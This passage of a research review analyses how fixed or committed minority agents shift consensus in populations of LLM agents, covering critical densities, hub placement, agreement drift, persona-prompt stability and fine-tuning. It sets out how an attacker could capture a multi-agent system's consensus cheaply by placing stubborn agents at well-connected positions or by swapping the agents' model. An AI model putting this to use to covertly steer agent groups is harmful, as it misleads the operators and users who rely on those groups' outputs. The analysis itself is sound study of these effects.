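The paper doesn't specify whether the standard deviation includes the fixed agents, and a lot depends on this. Suppose it does, and all the regular agents agree perfectly on some value *m*. The standard deviation of the whole population is then

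$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;|0.95 - m|$$

At *p* = 10%, the square root is 0.3, so the group fails the test whenever *m* is below 0.55. A population in which 9,000 regular agents all hold exactly 0.30 would count as having no consensus.

This would explain much of the table. Groups that end up well above 0.55 lose little of their consensus, and those that end up lower lose most of it. Gemma 2 rejects false claims and accepts true ones, and the true claim accounts for a quarter of the runs. Gemma 2's rate of 25.9% is about what we would expect if only those runs still passed. Qwen2.5 3B generally drifts down, and its live groups finished below 0.5 even on the true claim, so it could fail on all four claims.

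The arithmetic can't explain Llama's fall to zero. Llama groups stay high on true claims, close to the fixed agents, so at least a quarter of the runs should have passed. Mistral's 9.9% is too low for the same reason.

Fixed agents can also cause real scatter among the regular agents. In each round, about a tenth of the regular agents hear a fixed agent. If the group is at 0.15 and those agents move halfway to 0.95, they end up at 0.55. The standard deviation among regular agents alone is then 0.12, just enough to fail the test. Drift pulls these agents back while the next tenth moves away. The outliers in any round are mostly agents who have just heard a fixed agent, so they don't form a lasting faction.

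This needs a large distance between the group and the fixed agents, so it can't explain the true claim either. Even with the fixed agents counted and the scatter added, groups above roughly 0.6 should pass. Llama's fitted responses must have spread the agents out some other way. For example, agents at neighbouring points on the scale may react very differently to a peer who says 95%.

Dhayalkar notes that polarisation did not increase for the 3B Qwen model, but this result is inconclusive because a run counted as polarised only if more than 20% of agents were below 0.33 and more than 20% were above 0.67. The fixed agents, who made up 10% of the population and stayed at 0.95, could not meet the second condition by themselves.

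Recomputing the standard deviation for regular agents only would show how much of the loss of consensus is real. The runs with fewer fixed agents offer another check. When 5% of agents are fixed, counting them makes the group fail the consensus test if the regular agents all share an opinion below 0.40. With 2% fixed, this happens only below 0.09, and with 1% it cannot happen. If consensus already drops sharply at 1%, the fixed agents are causing the regular agents to disagree with each other.

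The shift in the average also depends on whether the average includes the fixed agents. If it does, replacing a tenth of the population with agents at 0.95 raises it by up to 0.095, even if no regular agent changes its opinion. The largest observed shift, 0.15, exceeds that, so some regular agents did change their opinions. But with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the average moved by only about 0.03, and the replacement alone could account for roughly half of that.

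### Where live groups end up

Dhayalkar's models are small, and the agents exchanged only numbers. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) studied written discussions among 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents debated topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and a second model scored their messages from "against" to "for".

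The groups mostly reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final standard deviation averaged 0.08 when the prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinion, and 0.17 when they didn't. But averaging theory did not predict what the groups would agree on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into "for", "neutral" and "against", its predictions were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

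The topic mattered far more. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin usually stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. With veganism, groups drifted towards support instead. None of these groups had fixed agents, but about half of the agents were instructed to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion, which slows changes of opinion but doesn't prevent them.

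Averaging theory did predict how *fast* the agents came to agree. If everyone averages and then shifts by the same amount, the shift leaves the distances between agents unchanged, so disagreement shrinks at the usual speed while the point of agreement moves. Convergence at the predicted speed therefore doesn't show that the agents persuaded one another.

### What fixed agents could gain in these discussions

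Probine and colleagues estimated how strongly each force acts in written discussions, and their numbers allow a rough forecast for fixed agents. In their equations, an agent's next opinion is a weighted sum of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its first opinion and an opinion that the model prefers on that topic. Let *n* be the weight on neighbours, and *k* the combined weight on the preferred and first opinions. If a share *p* of a well-mixed group is fixed, the fixed agents' weight in the regular agents' final opinion is

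$$\frac{np}{np + k}$$

The weight on the current opinion drops out, because it affects only the speed.

| Model and topic | *n* | *k* | Fixed agents' weight at 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.165 | 0.173 | 8.7% | 32% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.221 | 7.2% | 28% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.100 | 0.204 | 4.7% | 20% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.385 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.327 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

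Gemma 3 agents discussing gun control are the most open to influence. They prefer an opinion of about 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other agents would settle near 0.28 if 10% of the group were fixed at −1, and near −0.05 if half were. With Llama 3.1, even fixing half the group would barely change the outcome.

These forecasts leave out homophily, the tendency to listen more to like-minded agents. Any effect it has would further reduce the influence of fixed agents with distant opinions. The forecasts also assume that agents would respond to fixed neighbours as they did to ordinary ones.

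Including the preferred opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, and on several topics a version with no social influence gave the best predictions. For Gemma 3 on climate, however, including it made the predictions slightly worse. Probine and colleagues also warn that this term may absorb other effects, such as those of the prompt and the method that turns posts into scores. If that method rates most posts as more favourable than they are, every agent will seem to prefer the favourable side.

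### Agreement drift

Drift can depend on the wording of the question. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 Llama 3.1 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. When half the agents started out strongly agreeing that it is and half strongly disagreeing, the group moved to the agreeing side within 20 to 40 rounds, except in a network where agents hardly ever met anyone from the other side.

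When two agents with opposing views debate a statement, they are more likely to move towards endorsing it than towards rejecting it. Cau and colleagues call this agreement drift and distinguish it from sycophancy, in which a model adopts its user's view.

A large enough majority can resist agreement drift. When 70% of agents began by disagreeing, disagreement remained the most common view, though without full consensus. When 90% began by disagreeing, the agreeing minority nearly vanished. If those minorities had consisted of fixed agents, they couldn't have vanished and the drift would have kept favouring them, but nobody tested this. The results come from single runs on one statement.

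Negating a statement shows whether agents prefer a position or just tend to agree with whatever is stated. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* used twelve topics, each with a statement and its negation, such as "Social media does have a positive impact on society" and the same sentence with "not". Llama 3.1 8B tended strongly to agree with both versions. Qwen2.5 7B leaned slightly towards disagreeing, and GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast had hardly any tendency either way.

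With a model like Llama, the wording of the statement under discussion could determine whether drift helps or hinders fixed agents, even though their position stays the same. In the insurer's example, "This claim should be refused" would help an agent that always votes to refuse, while "This claim should be paid" would hinder it. An operator can easily test for this by running the same discussion with both wordings.

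### Models with weaker preferences

In the same study, the model's preference on a topic explained more of the opinion changes than any other factor. Influence between agents mattered relatively more for GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two most capable models tested, partly because their agents changed their opinions very little, so a small social effect made up a larger part of the total.

Yang's results with newer models vary more by topic. Yang started groups at different average opinions and checked whether the differences persisted. They did on debatable questions, such as remote work and nuclear power, where the final average was within about two points of the starting average on a 100-point scale for all four models. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 dropped by 46 points on average, almost to zero, wherever they started, while Gemini 3.5 Flash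 groups didn't drop at all.

The scale's lower limit of zero could produce such a result. Yang therefore also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71%). Groups running on Qwen3.7 Max ended near 71 whether they began at 15 or at 90. Gemini groups also kept their starting average on these facts.

A fixed minority should therefore be more likely to succeed on questions where the model has no settled answer. But weak drift isn't enough, because the regular agents must also respond to others. In Yang's written discussions, Gemini agents stayed far apart, and fixed agents might have had as little effect on them as they had on each other.

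Retraining changes the model's preference. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects* reports that after a Mixtral model was trained on Telegram messages about climate change, its agents settled on opinions closer to those in the messages, including when the messages rejected the scientific consensus. In the 1,280 simulated discussions of medical statements in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, assigning social roles through prompts had little effect on what groups agreed on, while adding specialist models trained on medical material more than doubled the shift. Someone who can replace the regular agents' model may therefore be able to change the consensus without using fixed agents.

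## Where in the network the fixed agents sit

Most of the models so far let any agent meet any other. In a deployed system, an agent usually interacts with only some of the others, and some agents have far more contacts than the rest. A network represents these contacts as links between agents. An agent's degree is its number of links, and a hub is an agent with an unusually high degree. In a random regular network, every agent has the same degree and is linked to randomly chosen others.

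In mean-field models, all agents are equally well connected, so a fixed agent has the same effect wherever it sits. Each agent also meets a new partner drawn at random from the whole population every time, whereas an agent on a network keeps meeting the same few neighbours.

### Sparse networks in the classical theory

In the two-word naming game, the critical density is 9.8% when any agent can meet any other. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, calculated how this density changes when agents have only a few neighbours. They tracked the share of each kind of link, such as those between an agent that knows only A and one that knows only B. This takes nine equations instead of two, but it captures the tendency of neighbours to agree.

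With randomly placed fixed agents, the critical density falls to about 8.2% when agents have ten links on average, and to about 5% when they have four. The paper prints the first figure as 0.8205, evidently with a misplaced decimal point. On a sparse network, agents with the same opinion form blocks, and agents that know both words appear only at the borders. A fixed agent takes part in a large share of its neighbours' conversations, which probably helps it build a block even when fixed agents are rare overall.

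*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in simulations, sparse networks tip at a slightly lower share of committed agents than fully connected ones, but that above the threshold a fully connected population reaches consensus sooner.

### Hubs are the cheapest place to attack

Passaro and colleagues measured the first such thresholds for LLM populations on networks. They used the same lookup tables, population size (10,000) and threshold definition as in their fully connected tests.

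On the most uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 links, with an average of 8.6. The median critical density was 2.6% (about 260 agents) when the fixed agents occupied the hubs, 16.0% (about 1,600) when they were placed at random, and 34.9% (about 3,490) when they occupied the positions with the fewest links. On a second network, with few hubs and an average of 4.8 links, the medians were closer together, at 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. The critical density was never higher for hubs than for random positions, or higher for random positions than for the least connected ones.

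An attacker who can choose positions therefore needs about a sixth as many agents as one who can't. The attack requires only ordinary agents that keep repeating one word from well-connected positions, with no unusual messages and no access to the other agents.

### Counting link ends instead of agents

Much of this difference disappears if each fixed agent counts in proportion to its links. Every link has two ends, so the fixed agents' share of all link ends is

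$$p_{\text{link}} = \frac{\text{links of all fixed agents, added up}}{\text{links of all agents, added up}}$$

The best-connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network have 54.8 links on average, more than six times the overall average of 8.64. At the critical density of 2.6%, the hubs therefore have about 16% of all link ends (0.026 × 54.8 / 8.64). When agents are placed randomly, their share of link ends equals their share of the population. The least connected 34.9% of the population have four or five links each, which gives them only about 17% of the link ends.

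The same calculation works for the second network, using the degree distribution that Passaro and colleagues specify.

| Network | Position of fixed agents | Median critical density | Approximate share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hubs | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Many hubs | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Many hubs | Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Few hubs | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Few hubs | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
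| Few hubs | Fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

Theory gives a reason to expect this. In these simulations, the program picks a random link and lets the two agents at its ends interact. Suppose it also redrew all the links before every interaction, while keeping each agent's degree. A regular agent's next partner would be a fixed agent with probability $p_{\text{link}}$, whatever the regular agent's own degree. Well-connected agents would update more often, but towards the same steady state. The mean-field equations would still hold, with $p_{\text{link}}$ in place of *p*.

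An older model behaves the same way. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied a naming game in which only listeners update and some agents speak much more often than others. If the fixed agents are chosen at random, their critical density is 7.2%, the same as when everyone speaks equally often. If they are the most active agents, it falls to about 0.1% in the equations and about 0.2% in simulations. The most active 0.1% do 7.2% of the speaking, so the threshold is unchanged when measured as a share of messages. Similarly, a fixed agent has more weight with the majority-following agents described earlier when it appears several times in the list they read.

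The match for the LLM populations is only approximate. Each median covers 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction, and the median combination may differ between rows. Individual cases fit less well. For QwQ with "wife" and "husband", in the easier direction, the thresholds on the uneven network are 7.0%, 21.8% and 39.0%. Measured as shares of link ends, they are roughly 29%, 22% and 19%. Weighting by links reduces the difference between the highest and lowest thresholds from more than fivefold to about 1.5-fold, but it overstates the hubs' influence in this case.

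The right weight also depends on who starts conversations. If every agent starts the same number of conversations and picks a neighbour for each one, hubs lose some of their advantage. With 2.6% of agents fixed at the hubs, a regular agent with four links would then meet a fixed agent in about 12% of its interactions instead of 16%.

### What lasting neighbours add

Weighting fixed agents by their links can't be the whole correction, because it implies that randomly placed fixed agents need the same density on every network. The next table gives the median thresholds for random placement, with the average number of links in the column headings. "Strong" and "weak" describe the convention that the fixed agents oppose.

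| Model and convention | Regular (4) | Few hubs (4.8) | Many hubs (8.6) | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B, strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
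| Llama-3.1-70B, strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Sparser networks are easier to tip for GPT-4o, Phi-4, and QwQ's weak conventions, as classical theory predicts. Testing Phi-4 on a fully connected network would overestimate the share of fixed agents needed on the regular network by more than a factor of two. Llama's strong conventions are harder to tip on sparser networks, QwQ's strong conventions show no clear trend, and the differences for Llama's weak conventions are too small to measure.

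The regular network is the most useful comparison because every agent has four links, so no position is better connected than another. If the links changed before every interaction, the equations would be the same as those for the fully connected population. The difference between the first and last columns must therefore arise because the links stay fixed and the same agents keep meeting.

When the links in a network don't change, some regular agents are by chance exposed to fixed agents much more than others. At a density of 12.8% on the regular network, about 8% of regular agents have at least two fixed agents among their four neighbours, so they always meet fixed agents in half or more of their interactions. In a fully connected population of the same density, every regular agent meets fixed agents in about one in eight interactions. The heavily exposed agents on the regular network are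 likely to switch first and then spread the new word to their own neighbours.

But lasting neighbours can also help preserve the old word, since two regular agents that meet repeatedly keep rewarding each other for using it. This might be why Llama's strong conventions are harder to overturn on sparse networks, though Passaro and colleagues don't establish the cause. Memory length could change which effect is stronger, but they tested only a memory of five interactions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how memory and network structure together affect whether LLM agents converge or split into local conventions, but its groups had only 16 agents.

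### Reshuffling the neighbours

Passaro and colleagues ran simulations that redrew all links before every interaction, but they used this control to study how conventions form, not to measure thresholds.

The clearest result involves Llama and the words "young" and "old". A large, fully connected population never settles on either word. On the regular network and the network with few hubs, every run reached consensus, even with 100,000 agents, but no run did so when the program reshuffled the neighbours. Consensus here must therefore depend on local agreement between agents that keep meeting. Such agreement isn't always enough. For "more" and "less", the regular network produced consensus in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents, and never in larger populations.

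Even when consensus formed, keeping the same neighbours usually delayed it. Reshuffling neighbours shortened the median time to consensus in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, and the ten slowest combinations became 45% faster. Local agreements can conflict, and resolving those conflicts takes time. The delay shrinks as agents gain contacts. QwQ populations on regular networks were up to 12 times slower than fully connected populations when each agent had four links, but at most 1.8 times slower when each had 16.

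The control also showed that hubs reach a high success rate slightly before other agents, and that reshuffling the neighbours hardly changes their lead. Hubs lead because they interact more often, as the link-end calculation also assumes. Repeating the threshold tests with reshuffled neighbours would show whether lasting neighbourhoods explain the poor fit for "wife" and "husband".

### Conventions that need no attack, or resist nearly any

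In 15 of the threshold tests, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any fixed agents. Populations that started on "short" abandoned it on every network. Those that started on "her" abandoned it on all three sparse networks but kept it when fully connected. Testing only a fully connected population would not have shown that "her" was unstable.

At the other extreme, 27 tests required at least 95% fixed agents, mostly for three QwQ word pairs. With "young" and "old", a fully connected population needed 99.2% fixed agents in one direction and 0.3% in the other. In the difficult direction, a regular agent receives the new word from nearly every partner and still repeats its own. Seven tests, all with the fixed agents in the least connected positions, had a threshold of 100%, which left no regular agents to convert. Better placement helps little for the three QwQ pairs, which required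 97.7% even with the fixed agents at the hubs of the uneven network.

### Communities

The networks in these tests have no communities, meaning groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Mistry and colleagues simulated their classical agents on a network of 1,222 political blogs divided into a liberal and a conservative camp. All the fixed agents were in one camp, and everyone else started with the other opinion. Capturing consensus took 15% fixed agents when they were chosen at random and 5% when they were chosen from the most active. After random rewiring removed the communities, these figures fell to 8.8% and 0.9%. The link-end calculation would not account for the protection that communities provide, because agents in the other camp rarely meet the fixed agents, however many links the fixed agents have in total.

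Communities can also preserve dissent without any fixed agents. In *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010) ran the naming game on a school friendship network of 1,127 students. After 10,000 rounds, 55% of runs still had three competing words. Fixed agents making up about 1% of the population were enough to bring such a network to consensus, if they were the students with the most friends. Beyond about 3%, adding more fixed agents did not speed up consensus.

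### Does topology matter after all?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* seems to contradict all of this. In its large simulations, connectivity and average degree explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. In its small live groups, changing the network moved the final opinion on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The two studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes. Dhayalkar's agents judged claims on which most models drift towards an answer of their own, whereas agents in the naming game have no correct answer to drift towards. Dhayalkar measured average credence, which can stay almost the same while a few agents change their minds. The naming game study measured whether the whole population switches, which a small change in exposure can decide near a tipping point.

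Dhayalkar's result also departs less from classical theory than the title suggests. In classical averaging models without fixed agents, the population's average stays roughly where it started on any of these networks, so connectivity shouldn't explain the final average there either. Connectivity should predict how quickly agents reach agreement, and in the discussions Yazici and colleagues ran, disagreement did shrink faster on denser networks.

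In convention experiments without fixed agents, the choice of network usually didn't change which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network Passaro and colleagues tried. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run on the fully connected network and "he" won every run on the regular network. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found a clear difference in how LLM discussions ended only between a fully connected network and one made mostly of local links. It does not claim that network structure caused the difference, partly because the number of links and their clustering changed together.

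The real disagreement is about fixed agents, where the two designs hardly overlap. Dhayalkar does not report placing fixed agents by degree, and used at most 10% fixed agents. If their positions were random, they held at most about 10% of the link ends on every network, so weighting agents by their number of links would predict that topology has little effect. Keeping the same neighbours could also have had little influence, because each simulated agent responded only to its own current opinion and one neighbour's, with no memory of earlier meetings.

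Some of Dhayalkar's networks have hubs, so the same simulations could test placement directly. In an idealised network with hubs, the best-connected 10% of agents have about 32% of the link ends. Fixed agents in those positions would reach regular agents about three times as often as randomly placed ones, and their initial pull on a group at 0.5 would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07 per round. That is slightly less than Llama's average drift of 0.09 on false claims, but close enough that the fixed agents could noticeably change where the group ends up.

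## Whether a persona prompt makes an agent fixed

Most fixed agents in the experiments so far could not change their opinions. Ashery and colleagues scripted theirs, Passaro and colleagues simulated theirs, and Dhayalkar's program held its fixed agents at a constant credence. In practice, someone who wants a fixed agent would usually write a persona prompt, a system prompt that assigns an agent a character or an opinion to keep, and rely on the language model to follow it. The measured thresholds apply to such agents only if the model keeps following the prompt.

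A prompt seems to have kept the stubborn agent's opinion fixed enough in Abedini and colleagues' discussions. But that prompt also included an instruction to rebut everyone else, and most persona prompts are milder.

### Partisans who drift towards the model

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. A Republican and a Democrat then debated topics such as gun violence and climate change with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". After each round of replies, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and these ratings never entered the conversation.

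Across 40 debates per topic, the agent without a political persona kept its position, and the partisans moved towards it. They moved in the same direction even without that agent. Two Republican agents talking to each other also became more moderate, although like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk. Pressure from opponents therefore can't be the whole cause. The partisans were drifting towards the model's default view, as the regular agents in earlier sections did.

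So the agent with no assigned opinion behaved most like a fixed agent. A persona prompt is probably least reliable when it assigns an opinion different from the one the model would give anyway.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 answers from an agent with a partisan persona, which took under ten minutes on one graphics card. Before training, the agent without a persona rated racism at 8.4 out of 10. After the strongest version of this training, its rating fell to 1.9, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 59.0% to 48.6%. A second training method lowered the rating to 0.4 but the test score only to 57.0%.

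They conclude that fine-tuning can make agents hold a view consistently, whereas the effect of a prompt is temporary. But all three agents in each debate ran on the retrained model, so the experiment shows only that training changes the opinion towards which the whole group drifts. It did not test whether one retrained agent would hold out among agents running on the original model, which is what matters for a fixed minority.

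### Longer debates and newer models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between pairs of agents on 20 controversial topics. The system prompts made one agent a supporter and the other an opponent, and gave both reasons. After every turn, each agent filled in a questionnaire rating its own stance from 1 to 5.

When the two agents ran on different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to soften towards neutral in either role, and GPT opponents became more supportive as the debate went on. Grok agents kept a strongly supportive stance throughout. Grok also leaned towards support when it had no assigned role, so this persistence may come as much from the model as from the prompt.

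A common explanation for drift is that as a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies that suggest this, including one from 2024 that found significant drift within eight rounds. The explanation doesn't fit Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates very well, because their agents changed most in the first cycle of replies, when the conversation was still short, and changed little after each had spoken three times.

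*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes simulated groups of advisers in which agents often justified their positions by their personas and rarely reversed a stance once they had stated it. However, *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites evidence that persona prompts are unstable, especially when several agents interact. Anyone relying on a persona prompt to keep an agent's opinion fixed would therefore have to test it with the model, topic and opponents they plan to use.

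### Holding an opinion without stating it

An agent can also hide the opinion its prompt gives it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), Yashwanth YS assigned 16 of 20 agents a private belief against some policy, such as a full return to the office, and made the other four supporters. The prompts also told the dissenters that they seemed to be in the minority and that they wanted to fit in. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, 64% to 94% of the dissenters made neutral or supportive statements in the discussion. When the prompts left out both of those statements, 52% to 92% still did.

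Other agents can respond only to what they read. If 80% of the group have dissenting persona prompts but 94% of those dissenters conform, the other agents see dissent from only about 5% of the group. If 64% conform, they see it from about 29%. Counting persona prompts would therefore greatly overestimate the density of fixed agents.

The study measured private beliefs only before the discussion, so it can't show whether the dissenters still disagreed afterwards or had come to accept the policy. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internals of models whose scripted peers repeated a wrong answer to a factual question. Agents that went along with their peers still computed the fact from which the right answer follows, though the causal evidence for this covers only Qwen models.

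To make an agent fixed, a prompt has to specify what the agent says. An agent told "You believe the policy is a mistake" can still stay silent, so the prompt needs an instruction such as "argue against the policy in every message." The agent may follow even that instruction less over time, and the effect on the minority size needed to capture consensus then depends on how its compliance declines.

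### When committed agents can give up

Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, worked this out for the two-word naming game. A committed agent in their model gives up after it has heard the opposing word *w* times in a row. It then becomes a regular agent. Hearing its own word even once resets the count. If *w* is infinite, the agent is fixed and the critical density is the familiar 9.8%. For finite *w*, they fitted

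$$p_c(w) \approx 0.098 + 0.3 \times 0.815^{\,w}$$

The table applies this formula. Its last column shows the average number of rounds a committed agent lasts if nine out of ten messages oppose it, which is $(0.9^{-w}-1)/0.1$. Each agent listens about once per round.

| Opposing messages in a row before giving up (*w*) | Critical density | Average time until the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1 round |
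| 3 | 26% | 4 rounds |
| 5 | 21% | 7 rounds |
| 10 | 14% | 19 rounds |
| 20 | 10% | 72 rounds |
| never | 9.8% | – |

The threshold rises because the minority has to convert the population before its own members give up. When truly fixed agents make up slightly more than 9.8% of a population, it takes 50 rounds or more to switch. Most agents with *w* = 10 would have given up by then, so a larger minority is needed to make the population switch sooner. Agents with *w* = 20 usually last long enough, and their threshold is almost the same as for fixed agents.

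If the members of a minority below the critical density can give up the new word, they all eventually do, and the population returns to full agreement on the old one. A fixed minority would keep a few regular agents using the new word.

Uneven commitment raises the threshold further. Suppose half the committed agents have *w* = 1 and the other half *w* = 19, so that the average is 10. Niu and colleagues average the thresholds for the two values, which gives 22% instead of 14%. The weak half gives up almost at once, leaving about 11% of the population strongly committed, which is just above what such agents need by themselves. A persona prompt that holds on some topics or against some opponents but fails on others could produce such a mixture.

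*Network resilience* (2020) suggests that variable commitment could reconcile the naming game with experiments on people. Values of *w* between 3 and 5 give thresholds of 21% to 26%, which would fit those experiments. But the minority in Damon Centola's experiment consisted of bots that never switched, so variable commitment can't have raised the threshold there.

### Lapsing for good, or lapsing and returning

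Nobody seems to have measured *w* for a prompted LLM agent, and counting opposing messages may be the wrong description anyway. If the prompt simply loses its force over time, the agent lapses whatever it hears. The voter model shows what this does when agents copy one peer. Fixed agents on A convert dissenters at the rate *p* per round, so if they stay fixed for *T* rounds on average and then become regular agents, the share that still holds B at the end is

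$$b_{\text{final}} = b(0)\,e^{-pT}$$

where *p* is the initial density of fixed agents. With 10% fixed agents, everyone else on B and *T* = 8, 40% of the population still holds B at the end. With *T* = 50, less than 1% does. Density and duration can substitute for each other, and 10% for eight rounds achieves as much as 1% for eighty.

However, the model normally rereads its system prompt before every reply, so an agent that has been talked out of its opinion may return to that opinion later. Mobilia's original zealot also lapsed and returned to its opinion, and its lapses hardly reduced its influence on a line or a flat grid.

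In averaging models too, a minority can keep most of its influence when its members are not completely fixed. In the anchored group from the section on gradual responses, regular agents have an openness of 0.8 and settle at 0.29 when 10% of the group is fixed at 1. If the prompted agents instead have an openness of 0.3, each reply is a compromise between their prompt and what they have just heard. They then settle at 0.78 and the regular agents at 0.22, so the minority loses about a quarter of its effect. If the regular agents have no anchor, the softened minority still brings everyone to 1, because nothing pulls the group toward another opinion.

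An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by having a prompted agent argue against a hostile group and then replacing the group with neutral partners. If the prompt still works, the agent should move back towards its assigned opinion. An external belief layer, like the one Akbar and colleagues used, largely avoids the problem.

### Firm personas in a group of 25

If persona prompts do hold, a designer might also put them to good use by locking a few dissenters into a group to stop it from agreeing too quickly. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* comes close to testing this idea. Its 25 agents had everyday roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and their starting opinions were spread evenly over both sides of four political questions. Thirteen were "firm", meaning their prompts added that, like humans, they give more weight to information that supports their beliefs. The other twelve were "open".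 All the prompts let agents change their minds, so even the firm ones were not fixed agents in the strict sense.

The study paired every group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents replied for ten rounds and saw only their own previous text. A separate model scored each reply from −1 to 1. In the solo runs, the variance of the scores fell from 0.573 to 0.324, even without any exchange between agents. Nearly all of this drop came between the first and second rounds, and the personas then held steady for the remaining eight. Each prompt repeated the persona and included only the latest texts, so a growing conversation can't have caused the drop. Part of it may come from the prompts, since only the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

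The firm agents' opinions did not hold in groups. Groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs, and average variance fell to 0.113. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The firm agents had started evenly split between the two sides, so about six of them must have crossed to the other side's extreme in each of those 21 runs.

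That is strong evidence against relying on a sentence about confirmation bias to keep an agent's opinion fixed. The sentence may still have had some effect, because the researchers never ran the same groups without it. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Stronger measures helped somewhat. One had agents write a private reply, hidden from peers, and told them to rely on their own view in public. The private replies lost at least half their variance in 104 of 108 runs, nearly as often as ordinary replies had, so the agents were evidently not hiding dissent behind polite agreement. Another measure changed how agents read and weighed arguments by removing names, bringing back arguments from a side that had almost vanished, and accepting a change of opinion only if it happened under two different orderings of the arguments. Average final variance then rose to 0.226, the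 highest of any method, and no group reached full consensus. In most runs the variance still halved by round ten, about a round later than before.

### Roles without opinions

Many simulations use personas that describe a person and leave the opinion to the model. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, had 100 agents rate a film from 1 to 10, one after another. Only some groups had personas, and in some groups each agent saw the average of all earlier ratings.

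Agents given neither a persona nor past ratings almost always rated films positively. With personas alone, ratings varied and neither likes nor dislikes gained a lasting lead. When agents with personas also saw the average of earlier ratings, an early lead for one side tended to grow until the last ratings lay close together. Each agent rated a film only once, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would have kept its opinion.

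*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* compared role prompts with fine-tuning. Groups of 48 agents judged whether medical statements, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", were correct. The paper measured consensus as the share of agents giving the most common answer. When all agents ran on the same model and had random job titles, this share rose by 0.03 to 0.04 over ten rounds, which was not significantly different from the rise when everyone had the same title. When some agents ran on specialist versions of the model, fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine or chemistry, it rose by 0.17 to 0.19. These figures come from a revised version of the paper with 2,560 runs and replace the earlier finding that specialists more than doubled the shift.

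The contrast is easy to overinterpret because 65% of the runs with job titles alone began in complete agreement, so their agreement could not increase. Groups with specialists began with agreement of about 0.70 and also finished with less agreement than the groups with job titles alone. Fine-tuning gave agents different starting beliefs, and some of those differences survived the discussion, while job titles mainly made agents change their answers back and forth. None of the titles told an agent what to think about a drug, so the study provides little evidence about prompts that assign an opinion.

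### Whose dissent does a diversity score count?

Suppose a designer does manage to lock some dissenters in place. As with Dhayalkar's consensus rate, a score that counts the locked agents can then change even if the regular agents stay as uniform as before. Let $V_r$ and $V_f$ be the variance of opinion among regular and fixed agents, and $m_r$ and $m_f$ their average opinions. The variance of the whole group is

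$$V = (1-p)\,V_r + p\,V_f + p(1-p)(m_r - m_f)^2$$

Only the first term reflects disagreement among the regular agents. If 20% of a group is fixed at −1 and everyone else agrees on +1, that term is zero and the total is 0.64. The groups in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* started lower, at 0.573, with opinions spread over the whole scale.

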